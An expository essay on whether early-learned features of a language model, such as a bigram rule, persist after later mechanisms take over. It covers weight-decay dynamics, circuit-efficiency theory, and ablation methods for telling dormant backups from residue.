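# Whether a neural network's older features persist after newer ones take over

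## The question and where it comes from

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word in a text is. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them through a great many small corrections, and the model's predictions improve in stages. At first they reflect little more than how common each word is. Later they reflect the previous word, so that "York" becomes likely after "New" whatever the sentence is about. Later still, they depend on the sentence as a whole. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) traced these stages by comparing models' predictions at successive points in training with the frequencies of words and word pairs. The predictions came closest to the word-pair frequencies early in training, then moved away from them as the models learned to make finer distinctions.

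The rule of that middle stage is easy to write down. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, works it through for the phrase "that iguana": count how often "that iguana" occurs in a body of text, and divide by how often "that" occurs. For any previous word $v$ and next word $w$,

$$p(w \mid v) = \frac{\text{count}(v\,w)}{\text{count}(v)}.$$

This is a bigram model. An n-gram model does the same with the last $n-1$ words instead of one. Such models predate the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They model language poorly because the previous word rarely determines the next one.

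Early in training, then, some part of the network computes roughly this ratio, and by the end the network has a much better mechanism. What happened to the first rule? Training may have erased it. The weights that carried it may remain but do nothing, or they may still make "York" slightly more likely whenever "New" appears. The better mechanism may also have developed from those weights and still depend on them. Anyone trying to explain what a part of a trained network does has to consider all of these possibilities.

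A transformer turns each word of its input into a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*, and the network computes its prediction from the final total. Adding does not by itself erase earlier results, so a new mechanism can outweigh an old one by adding larger numbers while the old one keeps adding its small ones.

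A *feature* is a direction or a unit in the network's activations (the numbers it computes for a given input) that responds to a recognisable property of that input, such as "the previous word was New". A *circuit* is a set of features or components, with the weights between them, that together carry out a computation. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a circuit is a part of the network's computational graph that is sufficient to produce a chosen behaviour. A set of parts can be sufficient without being complete, so an old feature that still contributes a little to the behaviour may fall outside the circuit that a researcher reports.

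A *checkpoint* is a copy of the network's weights saved at one moment of training. *Ablation* means removing a feature or component, by setting it to zero or to an average value, to see what changes. Trott and a co-author studied attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information from one word to another) that link an ambiguous word such as "lamb" to a neighbouring word that settles its meaning, such as "marinated". They ablated these heads at every checkpoint. This made no difference early in training, before the model could tell the two senses apart, but harmed performance later. The harm was smaller in larger models, because several heads did overlapping work. A small effect can therefore mean either that a part is doing nothing or that another part can do the same work.

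"Older" here means earlier in training, not earlier in the layers. The first layer runs first on every input throughout training, and a feature in the final layer may well date from the first days of training. The bigram rule, one of the oldest rules a model learns, needs no layers. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a transformer with no layers, only a step that turns words into numbers and a step that turns numbers back into word probabilities, can model only bigram statistics. In a full-sized model, some of the bigram rule may therefore run straight from input to output, bypassing every layer.

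### Saphra's evolutionary argument

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, posed the question in terms borrowed from biology. Her essay *Interpretability Creationism* (Saphra, 2023), published in the online magazine The Gradient, calls methods "creationism" if they look only at the finished model and ignore how it developed. Her opening example is the cuckoo, which tricks other birds into raising its young. Before they understood how brood parasites evolved, Europeans believed for centuries that a cuckoo's egg honoured the nesting bird, who fed her guest out of Christian hospitality. Saphra thinks researchers make a similar mistake when they find a tidy pattern inside a network and assume that the network needs it.

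The pattern has other possible explanations, each with a parallel in evolution. It may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and have lost a function it served early in training. It may be a side effect, like junk DNA, which makes up most of the genome without influencing the body. It may have been a prerequisite for something else, just as light sensing had to exist before a complex eye could develop. Or two structures may have competed, as when an animal with a keen sense of smell relies less on its eyes and its sight becomes less sharp.

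She expects vestigial features mainly because early models are so unlike late ones. Language models behave like n-gram models at first and show linguistic patterns later. She also cites the information bottleneck hypothesis, that a network memorises its inputs early and then compresses its representations to what is relevant to the output. The memorised material may be no use on new data and yet have been a necessary step. In the essay, she argues that superseded features should exist but does not show one inside a language model.

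The biological readings also answer different questions. A tailbone and a stretch of junk DNA may look equally useless today, but the tailbone's ancestor once did a job. No test on the finished network can reveal that kind of difference. Calling something a prerequisite describes how a later structure came about, but not whether that structure still depends on it. It may, as eyes still depend on light-sensing cells, or it may not, as a finished building no longer needs its scaffolding. Whether an early solution helps or hinders its successor is also open. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) trained small transformers that passed through single-word, word-pair and word-triple strategies, with long plateaus and sudden drops in error between them. It ends by suggesting that simple but incomplete solutions may be common in language modelling, and that researchers can ask of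 each one whether it speeds up or slows down the formation of the more accurate circuit.

Saphra advises running any analysis of a finished model on several earlier checkpoints as well, because in one of her own studies the finished models alone could have misled her. She and her co-authors had trained text classifiers many times from different random starting points and found that the resulting models fell into clusters, which handled new data differently. They suspected that each run had become stuck in its own region of the space of possible weights, but one cluster might instead have contained slower runs that were still moving towards the other. They settled the question by checking several checkpoints, which showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, though some models did cross to the better cluster. She grants that causal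 claims also require interventions, and that some simple claims, such as that a particular neuron activates for a particular property, can be made without studying the model's training history.

### The possible fates

A feature that once carried a computation is *superseded* when a mechanism learned later takes over its main role. Any of the following may then happen to it.

- Training may *remove* it, so that later checkpoints hold no trace. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, describes a case in *200 COP in MI: Analysing Training Dynamics*: small networks first memorise the answers to arithmetic problems, then slowly build a general method, and finally clear out the parameters that held the memorised answers.
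- It may survive as *residue*. Ablating it changes nothing measurable, even in a network whose newer mechanism the researcher has also disabled. This is leftover noise in the strict sense.
- It may become a *dormant backup*. Ablating it changes nothing as long as the newer mechanism works, but when that mechanism is removed or fails, the old feature matters again. A model that cannot make sense of a garbled sentence might fall back on "York" after "New".
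- It may remain as a *retained side mechanism*, which still changes the output of the intact network, though by less than the newer mechanism does.
- It may become a *reused part*. The newer mechanism takes the old feature as an input: the model might use "the previous word was New" to work out that the sentence concerns a city, and predict from there. Ablating the old feature then damages the new mechanism too.

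Authors use "vestigial" loosely for several of these. The comparison to the tailbone does not help to choose among them, because the tailbone lost its original function long ago but still has muscles attached to it.

A feature can be sorted into this list only if it has been superseded, which is harder to establish than it sounds. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges et al., 2024) found that the size of a circuit can fluctuate considerably during training even while the model implements the same algorithm. A head that drops out of a circuit may have been replaced by another that does the same job in exactly the same way, in which case nothing better has superseded it.

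A feature can also look useless because the researcher measured the wrong thing. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examined features that play no part in predicting the next word or, in its main example, the next move in the board game Othello. It traced them to parts of the training signal that don't come from that immediate prediction. Such a feature was never superseded, but a researcher who ablated it and scored only the next prediction could easily mistake it for a leftover from earlier in training.

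The list sorts features by whether they still have an effect, and that effect can be harmful. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed language models through a period in which they did worse than chance on a task with a repeated name. The models were already copying that name, which hurt their performance, while the mechanism that would later suppress the copying was still weak. Giving the early model the mature model's suppressing parameters moved its behaviour part of the way towards the mature state. An older feature can thus persist while a newer mechanism suppresses it, and someone who sees only the good final performance would not suspect it. The paper also reports that computations that hurt performance early in training can become useful once other parts of the model have developed.

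### Whether the finished network is enough

Saphra restated her case in an interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). Her example of a vestigial property was a neuron in an image classifier that activates strongly for one class, such as cats, even though the classifier does better without it. The interviewer asked why it isn't enough to edit a finished network's activations and record the consequences, as many researchers do. Saphra answered that shutting off a neuron may well ruin a model's French, but the neuron may interact strongly with the rest of the model, so the researcher may misinterpret the damage. She would also like to see a structure and its supposed function arise together. In one masked language model (a model that learns by filling in blanked-out words), for example, an internal structure developed, and immediately afterwards the model improved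 quickly at certain difficult points of grammar.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar limit in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Ablating a head in the final model shows that the behaviour needs the head at that checkpoint, but not that the head's formation caused the ability.

Ablation is the right way to test whether an old feature still does anything in the finished network, as long as the test accounts for backups and interactions. But it can't show whether the feature is old. A feature that is weak at the last checkpoint may be a former main mechanism in decline, a new one on the rise, or one that was always minor. A study of persistence therefore also needs evidence from earlier in training. This is scarce because, as Saphra told Quanta, companies rarely give access to intermediate checkpoints, and researchers even more rarely see more than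 one training run of a large model.

By 2026 the argument had grown from an essay into a research programme. In *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), including Saphra, describe models as snapshots of evolving processes. They argue that a science of AI should learn to predict what training will produce, then to intervene in training, and eventually to design it. They complain that most circuit analysis covers a single model, often at a single checkpoint. They also point out that some popular interpretability methods give plausible results even on untrained networks with random weights. It is therefore worth comparing a trained network with an untrained one before calling a pattern a leftover of training.

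Biderman and colleagues answer opponents including engineers who think trial and error is enough and safety researchers who say fixes after training cannot wait for theory. They concede that such fixes are often necessary, and their best example of successful prediction is still predicting the overall error rate, not any particular mechanism. Barez and colleagues add that nearly all demonstrations of internal changes leading to changes in behaviour are retrospective, meaning that researchers first worked out the finished mechanism and then looked for it in earlier checkpoints.

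Nanda defends that order of work. On the podcast AXRP (2023), he said the core of the field is taking a single checkpoint and understanding it. In his own study of the arithmetic networks, he worked hard on the final network, and the account of its training then "just fell out". In *200 COP in MI*, he doubts that researchers need training dynamics to understand a finished model, but he makes an exception if models are full of irrelevant "vestigial organs" learned early on. The disagreement over method therefore depends largely on how common such leftovers are. When the AXRP host asked whether he had seen any in practice, Nanda said he knew of no concrete example but would be very surprised if it did not happen.

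Chris Olah (2021) gives a reason to doubt that expectation in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, a rough note that he labels speculative. He compares features to species competing for a niche. If two circuits compute similar things and one does it better, the weaker one gradually stops receiving the corrections that sustain it, until other circuits take over its neurons. If this is right, the bigram rule should disappear. But Olah adds that the information the two circuits provide must substantially overlap, and he wonders whether larger models leave room for more features with similar niches. A crude rule could therefore survive if it still contributes something its successor lacks, or if the network has capacity to spare.

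## What training does to a feature that is no longer needed

Olah's comparison with a niche depends on the weaker circuit losing the corrections that sustain it. Those corrections come from the loss gradient, which measures how the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) would change if each weight moved slightly. At each step, the optimiser uses the gradient to update the weights and lower the loss. In next-word prediction, the push towards the correct word equals one minus the probability that the model already gives it. Suppose the bigram rule alone gives "York" a probability of 0.6 after "New", so the push is 0.4. If a newer mechanism raises the probability to 0.99, the push falls to 0.01 for both mechanisms, because both add to the same total. The old rule then gets almost no push, even though its own prediction is no worse than before.

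The older feature sometimes makes mistakes, as in the phrase "New ideas", where it raises the probability of the wrong word and the gradient pushes its weights down. Weight decay also shrinks these weights slightly at each step, as it does every weight. The gradients add noise because each comes from a small sample of text. Competition with other features for a limited number of directions in the activations also affects the weights.

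### How fast an unused weight fades

The usual optimiser for language models is AdamW, which combines the Adam optimiser with weight decay. Leaving out some detail, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, write its rule as

$$w_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_{t-1} - \eta\,u_t,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay and $u_t$ is the update that Adam computes from the gradients. They give 0.1 as the typical $\lambda$ for language models. Take a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight that receives no gradient, so that $u_t$ is zero. Each step then multiplies the weight by 0.99997. It halves about every 23,100 steps, and after 100,000 steps about 5% of it is left.

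A feature usually needs at least two weights to affect anything, one to detect the property and one to pass the result on. Its effect depends on their product. If both weights shrink at this rate, about 0.25% of the effect is left after 100,000 steps.

*How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) describes the same process by treating the current weights as a moving average of past updates. An update's share of that average fades exponentially over a timescale of $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, here about 33,000. The bigram rule comes from some of the oldest updates, so it fades unless later gradients keep renewing it.

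In practice the learning rate $\eta$ falls during training, which slows decay because each step shrinks a weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$. Bergsma and colleagues show that how much of the initial random weights survives depends on the average learning rate over the run. The same arithmetic applies to any weight that no longer receives a gradient. With the settings above, the share of a single weight left after a run of 100,000 steps is as follows.

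| When the gradient stops | Constant learning rate | Learning rate falling steadily to zero |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 22% |
| Halfway through | 22% | 69% |
| With a tenth of the run left | 74% | 98.5% |

The weights barely change late in a training run, so a feature that stops being needed then will mostly remain in the finished network, whether or not it does anything.

A longer training run does not necessarily erase more of an old feature. Bergsma and colleagues note that, on the moving-average view, a run with ten times as many steps should use a tenth of the decay, which leaves the surviving share unchanged. Estimating the effect of decay on an old feature therefore requires the learning rate and decay as well as the number of steps. *Power Lines* (2025) applies the timescale to language-model pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.

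Bergsma and colleagues also point out that the moving-average view ignores how updates depend on the current weights. This dependence matters for old features because, if the bigram rule fades and predictions get slightly worse, a gradient reappears and pushes the rule's weights back up. The table holds only for a feature whose fading never changes the loss.

### Adam and small gradients

How much of a gradient it takes to stop the fading depends on the optimiser. Plain gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the gradient, so a gradient a thousand times smaller can hold up only a weight a thousand times smaller. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Call the result $r$. If the gradient always has the same sign and size, $r$ is 1 in magnitude however small the gradient is. If the gradient keeps changing sign, $r$ is close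 to zero. Growth balances decay when

$$|w| = \frac{|r|}{\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, an $r$ of only 0.002 maintains a weight of 0.02, so a small but consistent benefit could be enough to preserve a bigram rule.

Xie and Li (2024) prove a related result in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*. If AdamW uses the whole dataset at every step and the weights converge, decay limits the size of each weight to $1/\lambda$, here 10, rather than acting as a penalty that grows with the weight. Below that limit, decay does not favour smaller weights in the final solution. Language models, however, are trained on a sample of the data at each step, which adds noise to the gradient. If the old rule helps on one text in a thousand, its average gradient is small compared with the fluctuations, and $r$ is also small.

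Noise also moves weights that have no consistent gradient. If we treat Adam's updates as random steps of average size 1, a weight under the settings above fluctuates around zero at a typical distance of $\sqrt{\eta/2\lambda}$, or about 0.04. This noise hides an old weight of 0.1 that has faded to 0.005, but a pattern across many such weights stays detectable for longer. A thousand of them form a vector of length 0.16, while independent noise along that direction is still only about 0.04, so someone who knew the original pattern could detect it.

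### When two mechanisms coexist

So far the old feature has been fading by itself. But decay also affects how a network divides work between an old mechanism and a new one when both give the right answer. Let the margin $m$ be the amount by which the correct answer's score exceeds its rivals', and let

$$m = e_1 w_1 + e_2 w_2,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the strengths of the old and new mechanisms and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are their efficiencies, meaning the margin that each yields per unit of strength. The loss depends only on the total $m$. The penalty on the weights is $\frac{\alpha}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, with $\alpha$ setting how strong it is.

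What is the cheapest way to reach a given margin? Increasing $w_1$ slightly raises the penalty by $\alpha w_1$ per unit of strength, and hence by $\alpha w_1/e_1$ per unit of margin. At the optimum this must equal $\alpha w_2/e_2$, or the network could save by shifting some of the work. So

$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} = \frac{e_1}{e_2}.$$

Under a squared penalty, each mechanism's strength is proportional to its efficiency. Its contribution to the margin is efficiency times strength, so the two contributions are in the ratio $e_1^2 : e_2^2$. An old mechanism with 0.3 of the new one's efficiency supplies $0.09/1.09$ of the margin, or about 8%. It never disappears, because the penalty on it is negligible when its strength is small. Ablating this retained side mechanism would slightly lower the model's confidence and rarely change its answer.

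The result changes if each strength is itself a product of two weights, $w = ab$. The penalty now falls on $a$ and $b$, and the cheapest way to make a given product is to set them equal in size, which costs

$$\tfrac{\alpha}{2}(a^2+b^2) = \alpha|w|.$$

Each unit of strength now adds the same amount to the penalty, however strong the mechanism already is. A unit of margin adds $\alpha/e_1$ through the old mechanism and $\alpha/e_2$ through the new one, so the optimum uses only the more efficient mechanism. The old one goes to zero whether it is 0.3 or 0.9 times as efficient as the new one.

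Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, work out the corresponding effect for whole matrices. Attention heads multiply pairs of matrices, and weight decay on both matrices penalizes the summed strengths of the components in their product. By their formulas for a simple linear network, a penalty of strength 0.4 reduces components of strength 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 to 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. With a single matrix, it would divide each strength by 1.4, leaving all five above zero. With paired matrices, the two weakest components disappear because they contribute too little to offset the penalty, even though no better component replaces them.

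They also trained language models with 125 million parameters and found that more decay on the attention weights left fewer strong components in these products. In the finished Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the paired matrices were close to the balance that the theory predicts. Raising the attention decay from 0.1 to 0.25 made the small models' predictions slightly worse, so decay seems able to remove components that were still useful. But they counted components without recording when each one formed, so the results can't be used to tell whether older ones disappeared first.

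### The circuit-efficiency theory

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of the coexistence result. They wanted to explain grokking, the late switch from memorised answers to a general method, which Nanda describes in small arithmetic networks. In their theory, a circuit is efficient if it produces large output scores from small weights. Once the network gets every training example right, larger scores still lower the loss by making the right answers more confident, but weight decay penalises the larger weights needed to produce them. Training can therefore keep reducing the sum of the loss and this penalty by strengthening an efficient general circuit while weakening an inefficient memorising one.

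Their theorem depends on a number $\kappa$, defined so that multiplying all of a circuit's weights by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^\kappa$. The value of $\kappa$ is 1 for one layer and 2 for a product of two weights. When $\kappa$ is below 2, every circuit keeps a share of the output proportional to its efficiency raised to the power $2\kappa/(2-\kappa)$. When it is 2 or more, only the most efficient circuit remains. The old mechanism, with 0.3 times the new one's efficiency, supplies 8% of the margin at $\kappa = 1$, under 3% at 1.2 and less than 0.1% at 1.5, so it is almost completely removed well before $\kappa$ reaches 2.

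Varma and colleagues illustrated the theory with a simulation in which the two circuits were lookup tables with adjustable strengths. They set $\kappa$ to 1.2 and made the memorising circuit need twice the weight norm of the general one. By their theorem, the memorising circuit then contributes a ninth of the output. They use the simulation to check that their ingredients are enough to produce grokking, and do not claim that it predicts the numbers in real networks.

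Efficiency also depends on the amount of training data. A memorising circuit needs more weight for each extra example, while a general one handles new examples with no extra weight. The two should therefore be equally efficient at some critical dataset size. Below that size the memorising circuit is more efficient, and the theory predicts that a network that has already switched to the general method will return to memorising if it continues training on too few examples. Varma and colleagues confirmed this in small networks. Near the critical size, a few of their runs ended at middling accuracy, as a mixture of the two circuits would. A mechanism that has been replaced can thus return if later training data favour it, even if nothing of the original remains.

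"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" acknowledges limits to its theory. Grokking also happens without weight decay, though more slowly, so weight decay can't be the whole explanation. The theory leaves out other constraints, such as the limited capacity of a network's activations. It also relies on there being two distinct groups of circuits, with nothing in between. Language models have many circuits that each handle part of the task, and efficiency is less well defined for them because none gets everything right.

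### What the derivation leaves out

In the two-mechanism model, the old mechanism contributes more under Adam than under plain gradient descent. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that, for simple linear classifiers, plain gradient descent tends toward the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, while Adam tends toward the one whose largest weight is smallest. In this model, making the largest weight as small as possible means setting $w_1 = w_2$. The old mechanism then supplies $0.3/1.3$ of the margin, or about 23%, compared with 8% under plain gradient descent.

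Their own experiments are consistent with this. They trained two-layer networks on artificial data in which one input dimension was enough for a fairly good answer and a second one improved it. With plain gradient descent, the neurons used only the first dimension. With Adam, they used both. The experiments tested which features a network learns and did not follow a superseded feature over time, but they suggest that the optimiser used for language models suppresses secondary features less than calculations with a squared penalty imply. Kobayashi and colleagues nevertheless found that weak components disappeared in models they trained with AdamW.

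A bigger omission is that both mechanisms are right on every input in the model. In real text there are inputs on which only the old rule is right. Suppose these make up a fraction $q$ of the training data, each strength is a product of two weights, and the loss is the usual logistic one, whose slope at zero margin is one half. Comparing the benefit of the first bit of old mechanism with its cost shows that the optimum keeps it if

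$$\frac{q\,e_1}{2} > \alpha\left(1-\frac{e_1}{e_2}\right).$$

The factor in brackets accounts for the small benefit the old mechanism still provides on the shared inputs. With $e_1 = 0.3$, $e_2 = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.005$, that benefit offsets 30% of the mechanism's penalty. The inputs that only the old mechanism gets right must offset the other 70%, which requires a $q$ of about 2.3%. With a single layer, any $q$ is enough.

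For the bigram rule, one such input is the second word of a text, where the previous word is the only context and nothing can improve on the bigram ratio. In a text of 2,000 words, that is one position in 2,000, far below 2.3%. But the rest of the sentence also gives little help in many other places, such as lists of names. Whether the bigram rule survives may well depend on how common these places are, which has to be measured.

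The derivation also assumes that each mechanism has its own weights, but mechanisms in a network can share them. Some of the bigram rule may sit in the direct path from input to output. This path is a product of two matrices, so under the derivation training should remove the rule from it. But every other computation in the network also passes through those matrices, so training must maintain them anyway, and keeping the bigram rule there could take little extra weight. Similarly, if a newer mechanism takes the old feature as an input, the newer mechanism's gradient maintains the weights that detect that feature.

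### Competition for directions

Even without weight decay, the loss gradient will reduce an old feature that interferes with overlapping features more than it helps the prediction. Features overlap because networks tend to represent more of them than a layer has dimensions. A component that reads one feature then picks up a little of another. Overlap also leaves stray weights between unrelated features, which look a lot like remnants of old features.

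Most of the theory so far about what happens when two parts of a network could carry the same feature comes from linear networks with several parallel pathways. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) simulated a temporary deficit in one pathway and found that the other learned the corresponding features instead. This suggests that the pathway that starts learning a feature first has an advantage, which should help an older feature.

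*Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) shows that large, separate training steps can spread a feature across several pathways, whereas the usual analysis, which treats training as a smooth flow, predicts that each feature ends up in one. Early on, one pathway comes to dominate. But the loss is sharply curved around single-pathway solutions, so large steps make the weights oscillate there, and the oscillations spread the signal across the pathways again. Training might therefore keep several copies of a feature that smooth-flow theory would reduce to one. This work bears more directly on redundancy than on persistence, however, because its pathways are equally good, while the bigram rule and its successor are not.

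### A later phase that discards circuits

Some researchers think that training has a separate phase for clearing things out. de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, argue that a network first fits its training data quickly and then goes through a much longer phase of compression. They draw on the information bottleneck hypothesis, which Saphra also cites. In symbols, a good internal representation $T$ of an input $X$ with label $Y$ minimises

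$$I(T;X) - \beta\, I(T;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information (how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another) and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two aims.

One study trained small transformers on division modulo 96 and on the multiplication table of a group of permutations. In the division task, training error was close to zero after about 5,000 steps, but the network only got new examples right at around 100,000. In between, $I(T;X)$ fell, so the hidden layers were losing information about the input while predictions improved. The training used no weight decay, so the mechanism in the calculations above can't explain this loss of information.

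They use "circuit" to mean the set of neurons active for a particular input, together with the weights between them. A small change to the input can switch neurons on or off, which changes the circuit. They propose that the number of circuits falls as the boundaries between them line up, merge or move out of the range of actual inputs. This need not remove any feature, because a neuron whose boundary has moved out of range may be either permanently off or permanently on, and if it is on, it still adds to the output.

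It's also unclear how far the account extends to language models, which don't normally reach zero error on their training text before the supposed second phase. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) reports that pre-training brings language models close to the theoretical limit on compression, keeping only information relevant to the training objective. But the previous word is relevant to the next one, so a nearly optimal model should keep information about it. The theory also doesn't count duplicates, so if a newer feature already contains everything an older one carries, deleting the older one leaves the mutual information unchanged. The bottleneck is therefore a reason to expect a model to lose memorised details that don't help it predict, but hardly any reason to expect it to lose a crude rule that is merely redundant.

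### What favours each fate

People sometimes assume that a harmless feature will stay because training has no reason to remove it. But "not harmful" doesn't imply "kept". Decay and noise act on every weight to which they apply, and a feature with no effect on the loss has no gradient to counter them. It lasts only if training ends soon enough or something else maintains its weights. For the fates set out earlier, the theory suggests these conditions:

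- *Removal* is likely if the newer mechanism took over early, while the learning rate was high. It is also likely if the old feature worked through two or more layers of weights that nothing else uses, or interfered with other features.
- *Residue* is likely if the takeover came late, or if decay was weak. It can also result from uneven fading, as when the weights that detect "New" survive because another computation uses them, but the weights that raised "York" have gone.
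- A *dormant backup* is hard to maintain, because a feature that makes no difference to the intact network receives no gradient from it. One that has lasted a long time probably had some training inputs on which the newer mechanism failed, unless decay was too weak to matter.
- A *retained side mechanism* is likely if the old rule is nearly as efficient as the new one, has enough inputs that only it gets right, or receives a small but steady gradient under Adam.
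- A *reused part* is the safest of all. As long as the newer mechanism depends on it, any fading raises the loss and the gradient restores it.

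## How to tell a working leftover from noise

Suppose a researcher searches a finished language model for the bigram rule and finds a direction in its activations that responds whenever the previous word was "New". The researcher could find this direction with a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to predict a property of the input from the network's activations, or with a *feature dictionary*, a long list of learned directions whose sums approximately reproduce the activations. Both methods can show that the information is present, but not that any later part of the network uses it. If only the weights that detect "New" have survived, the probe will work as well as it did when the network still used the rule.

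A feature can be active and relevant to the question without affecting the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of informal research notes, describes two dictionary features that were active when a model had to name the colour of grass. Both responded to text about green, were in similar layers and directly raised the scores of green-related words. Inhibiting one of them changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other changed nothing. But testing only the grass question would have missed the second feature's effect on a different question. When the model was asked for the hex value of green, the code that web pages use for the colour, inhibiting that feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

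Anthropic also tested how well descriptions of features predict their effects. In each of ten groups of lookalike features, only one changed the model's answer, and another language model had to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means the right feature always ranked first, and random guessing gives 0.5. The ranking model scored 0.457 when it was given the texts that most activated each feature, and 0.355 when it was also given the words each feature makes more likely and the later features it connects to. Even the better score is poor, so researchers have to intervene on a feature to find out what it does.

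### Removing the old, the new and both

Ablating an old feature barely changes the loss whether the feature is residue or a dormant backup. The double-ablation test therefore measures the loss of four versions of the network: intact, without the old feature, without the newer mechanism, and without either. The losses below are invented to show the pattern that each fate of the old feature would produce.

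| Fate of the old feature | Intact | Old removed | New removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup | 2.00 | 2.01 | 2.60 | 3.40 | +0.79 |
| Residue | 2.00 | 2.01 | 2.60 | 2.61 | 0.00 |
| Retained side mechanism | 2.00 | 2.10 | 2.60 | 3.40 | +0.70 |
| Reused part | 2.00 | 2.55 | 2.60 | 2.62 | −0.53 |

The last column is

$$[L(\text{both}) - L(\text{new removed})] - [L(\text{old removed}) - L(\text{intact})].$$

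The left bracket is the drop in performance when the old feature is removed after the newer mechanism is already gone, and the right bracket is the drop when the old feature is removed from the intact network. For the dormant backup, these are 0.80 and 0.01. For residue, both are 0.01, which a real study would have to compare with measurement noise. Removing the reused part lowers performance by 0.55 in the intact network but by only 0.02 once the newer mechanism is gone, because nearly all of its effect passed through that mechanism.

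The interaction is positive for both the dormant backup and the retained side mechanism, so it can't distinguish them on its own. The right bracket does, but its size depends on the choice of measure. For example, if the total margin is 5, removing the mechanism from the previous section that supplies 8% of it lowers the margin by 0.4, whether or not the newer mechanism is present. But the logistic loss rises by only 0.003 in the intact network, where the answer is already nearly certain, and by 0.18 when the newer mechanism is gone. Judged by loss, the older mechanism looks like a dormant backup that becomes active when the newer one is removed, even though it contributes the same 0.4 to the margin in both cases. Studies of persistence should therefore report the output scores as well as the loss.

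A negative interaction is also ambiguous, because if removing the newer mechanism already reduces the network to guessing, removing anything else can't make it much worse. A researcher can check whether the newer mechanism reuses the old feature by removing that feature only from the mechanism's input. If the loss still rises to about 2.55, the damage occurs through the newer mechanism.

The test also depends on the ablation removing all of the newer mechanism and nothing else. If part of the mechanism remains, it may hide a backup. If the ablation also removes weights the old rule needs, such as the shared path from input to output, a working backup will look like residue.

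In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads do most of the copying of the right name. Ablating these three heads lowered the margin between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads compensated. Ablating the main heads and these backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

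Gong and colleagues score each remaining head by how much its ablation effect grows once the three main heads are removed. This score ranks a randomly chosen documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation and 50% for guessing. They also prove that no score based only on a part's activity, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact network can always find a backup, because a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant part can have the same values for all three.

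The method worked less well elsewhere. In twelve tests on four kinds of mechanism, its score agreed with a separate measure of compensation in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only about 0.12. The method also tests candidates one at a time, so two backups that compensate for each other might both appear inactive. An old rule that survives in several copies would be hard to detect for the same reason, and finding it would require removing the copies together.

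### When the rest of the network reacts

Removing one part of a network also changes what later layers do, because they read the altered activations. The calculation with four losses doesn't account for this. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied the effect in a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt and recorded how much every later layer then added to the score of the model's top-ranked word. When they replaced the output of a middle layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

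Some of the compensation came from a later attention layer that increased its contribution. The rest came from late feed-forward layers (layers that process each word position separately), which normally lower the score of the preferred word but now lowered it less. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, caused such compensation. McGrath and colleagues ruled that out as a general explanation, because their model compensated despite being trained without dropout.

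A toy network can illustrate two ways a network responds to ablation. Its output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ is the part to ablate and $f$ is a later part that reads it. If $f = -x$, the later part cancels the first and the output is always zero. If $f$ is zero while $x$ works but supplies the missing value when $x$ is gone, the output is always correct. Ablating $x$ changes the output in neither case. An old bigram feature that was cancelled as in the first case would look like residue, even though the network was still computing it and then suppressing it. Holding $f$ at its normal value during the ablation reveals the old feature's contribution, because $f$ can no longer adjust to offset its loss.

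Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary text. They compared what each head adds directly to the correct word's score with how far that score falls without the head. If a head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. They found such self-repair in many later heads across several families of models. It was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

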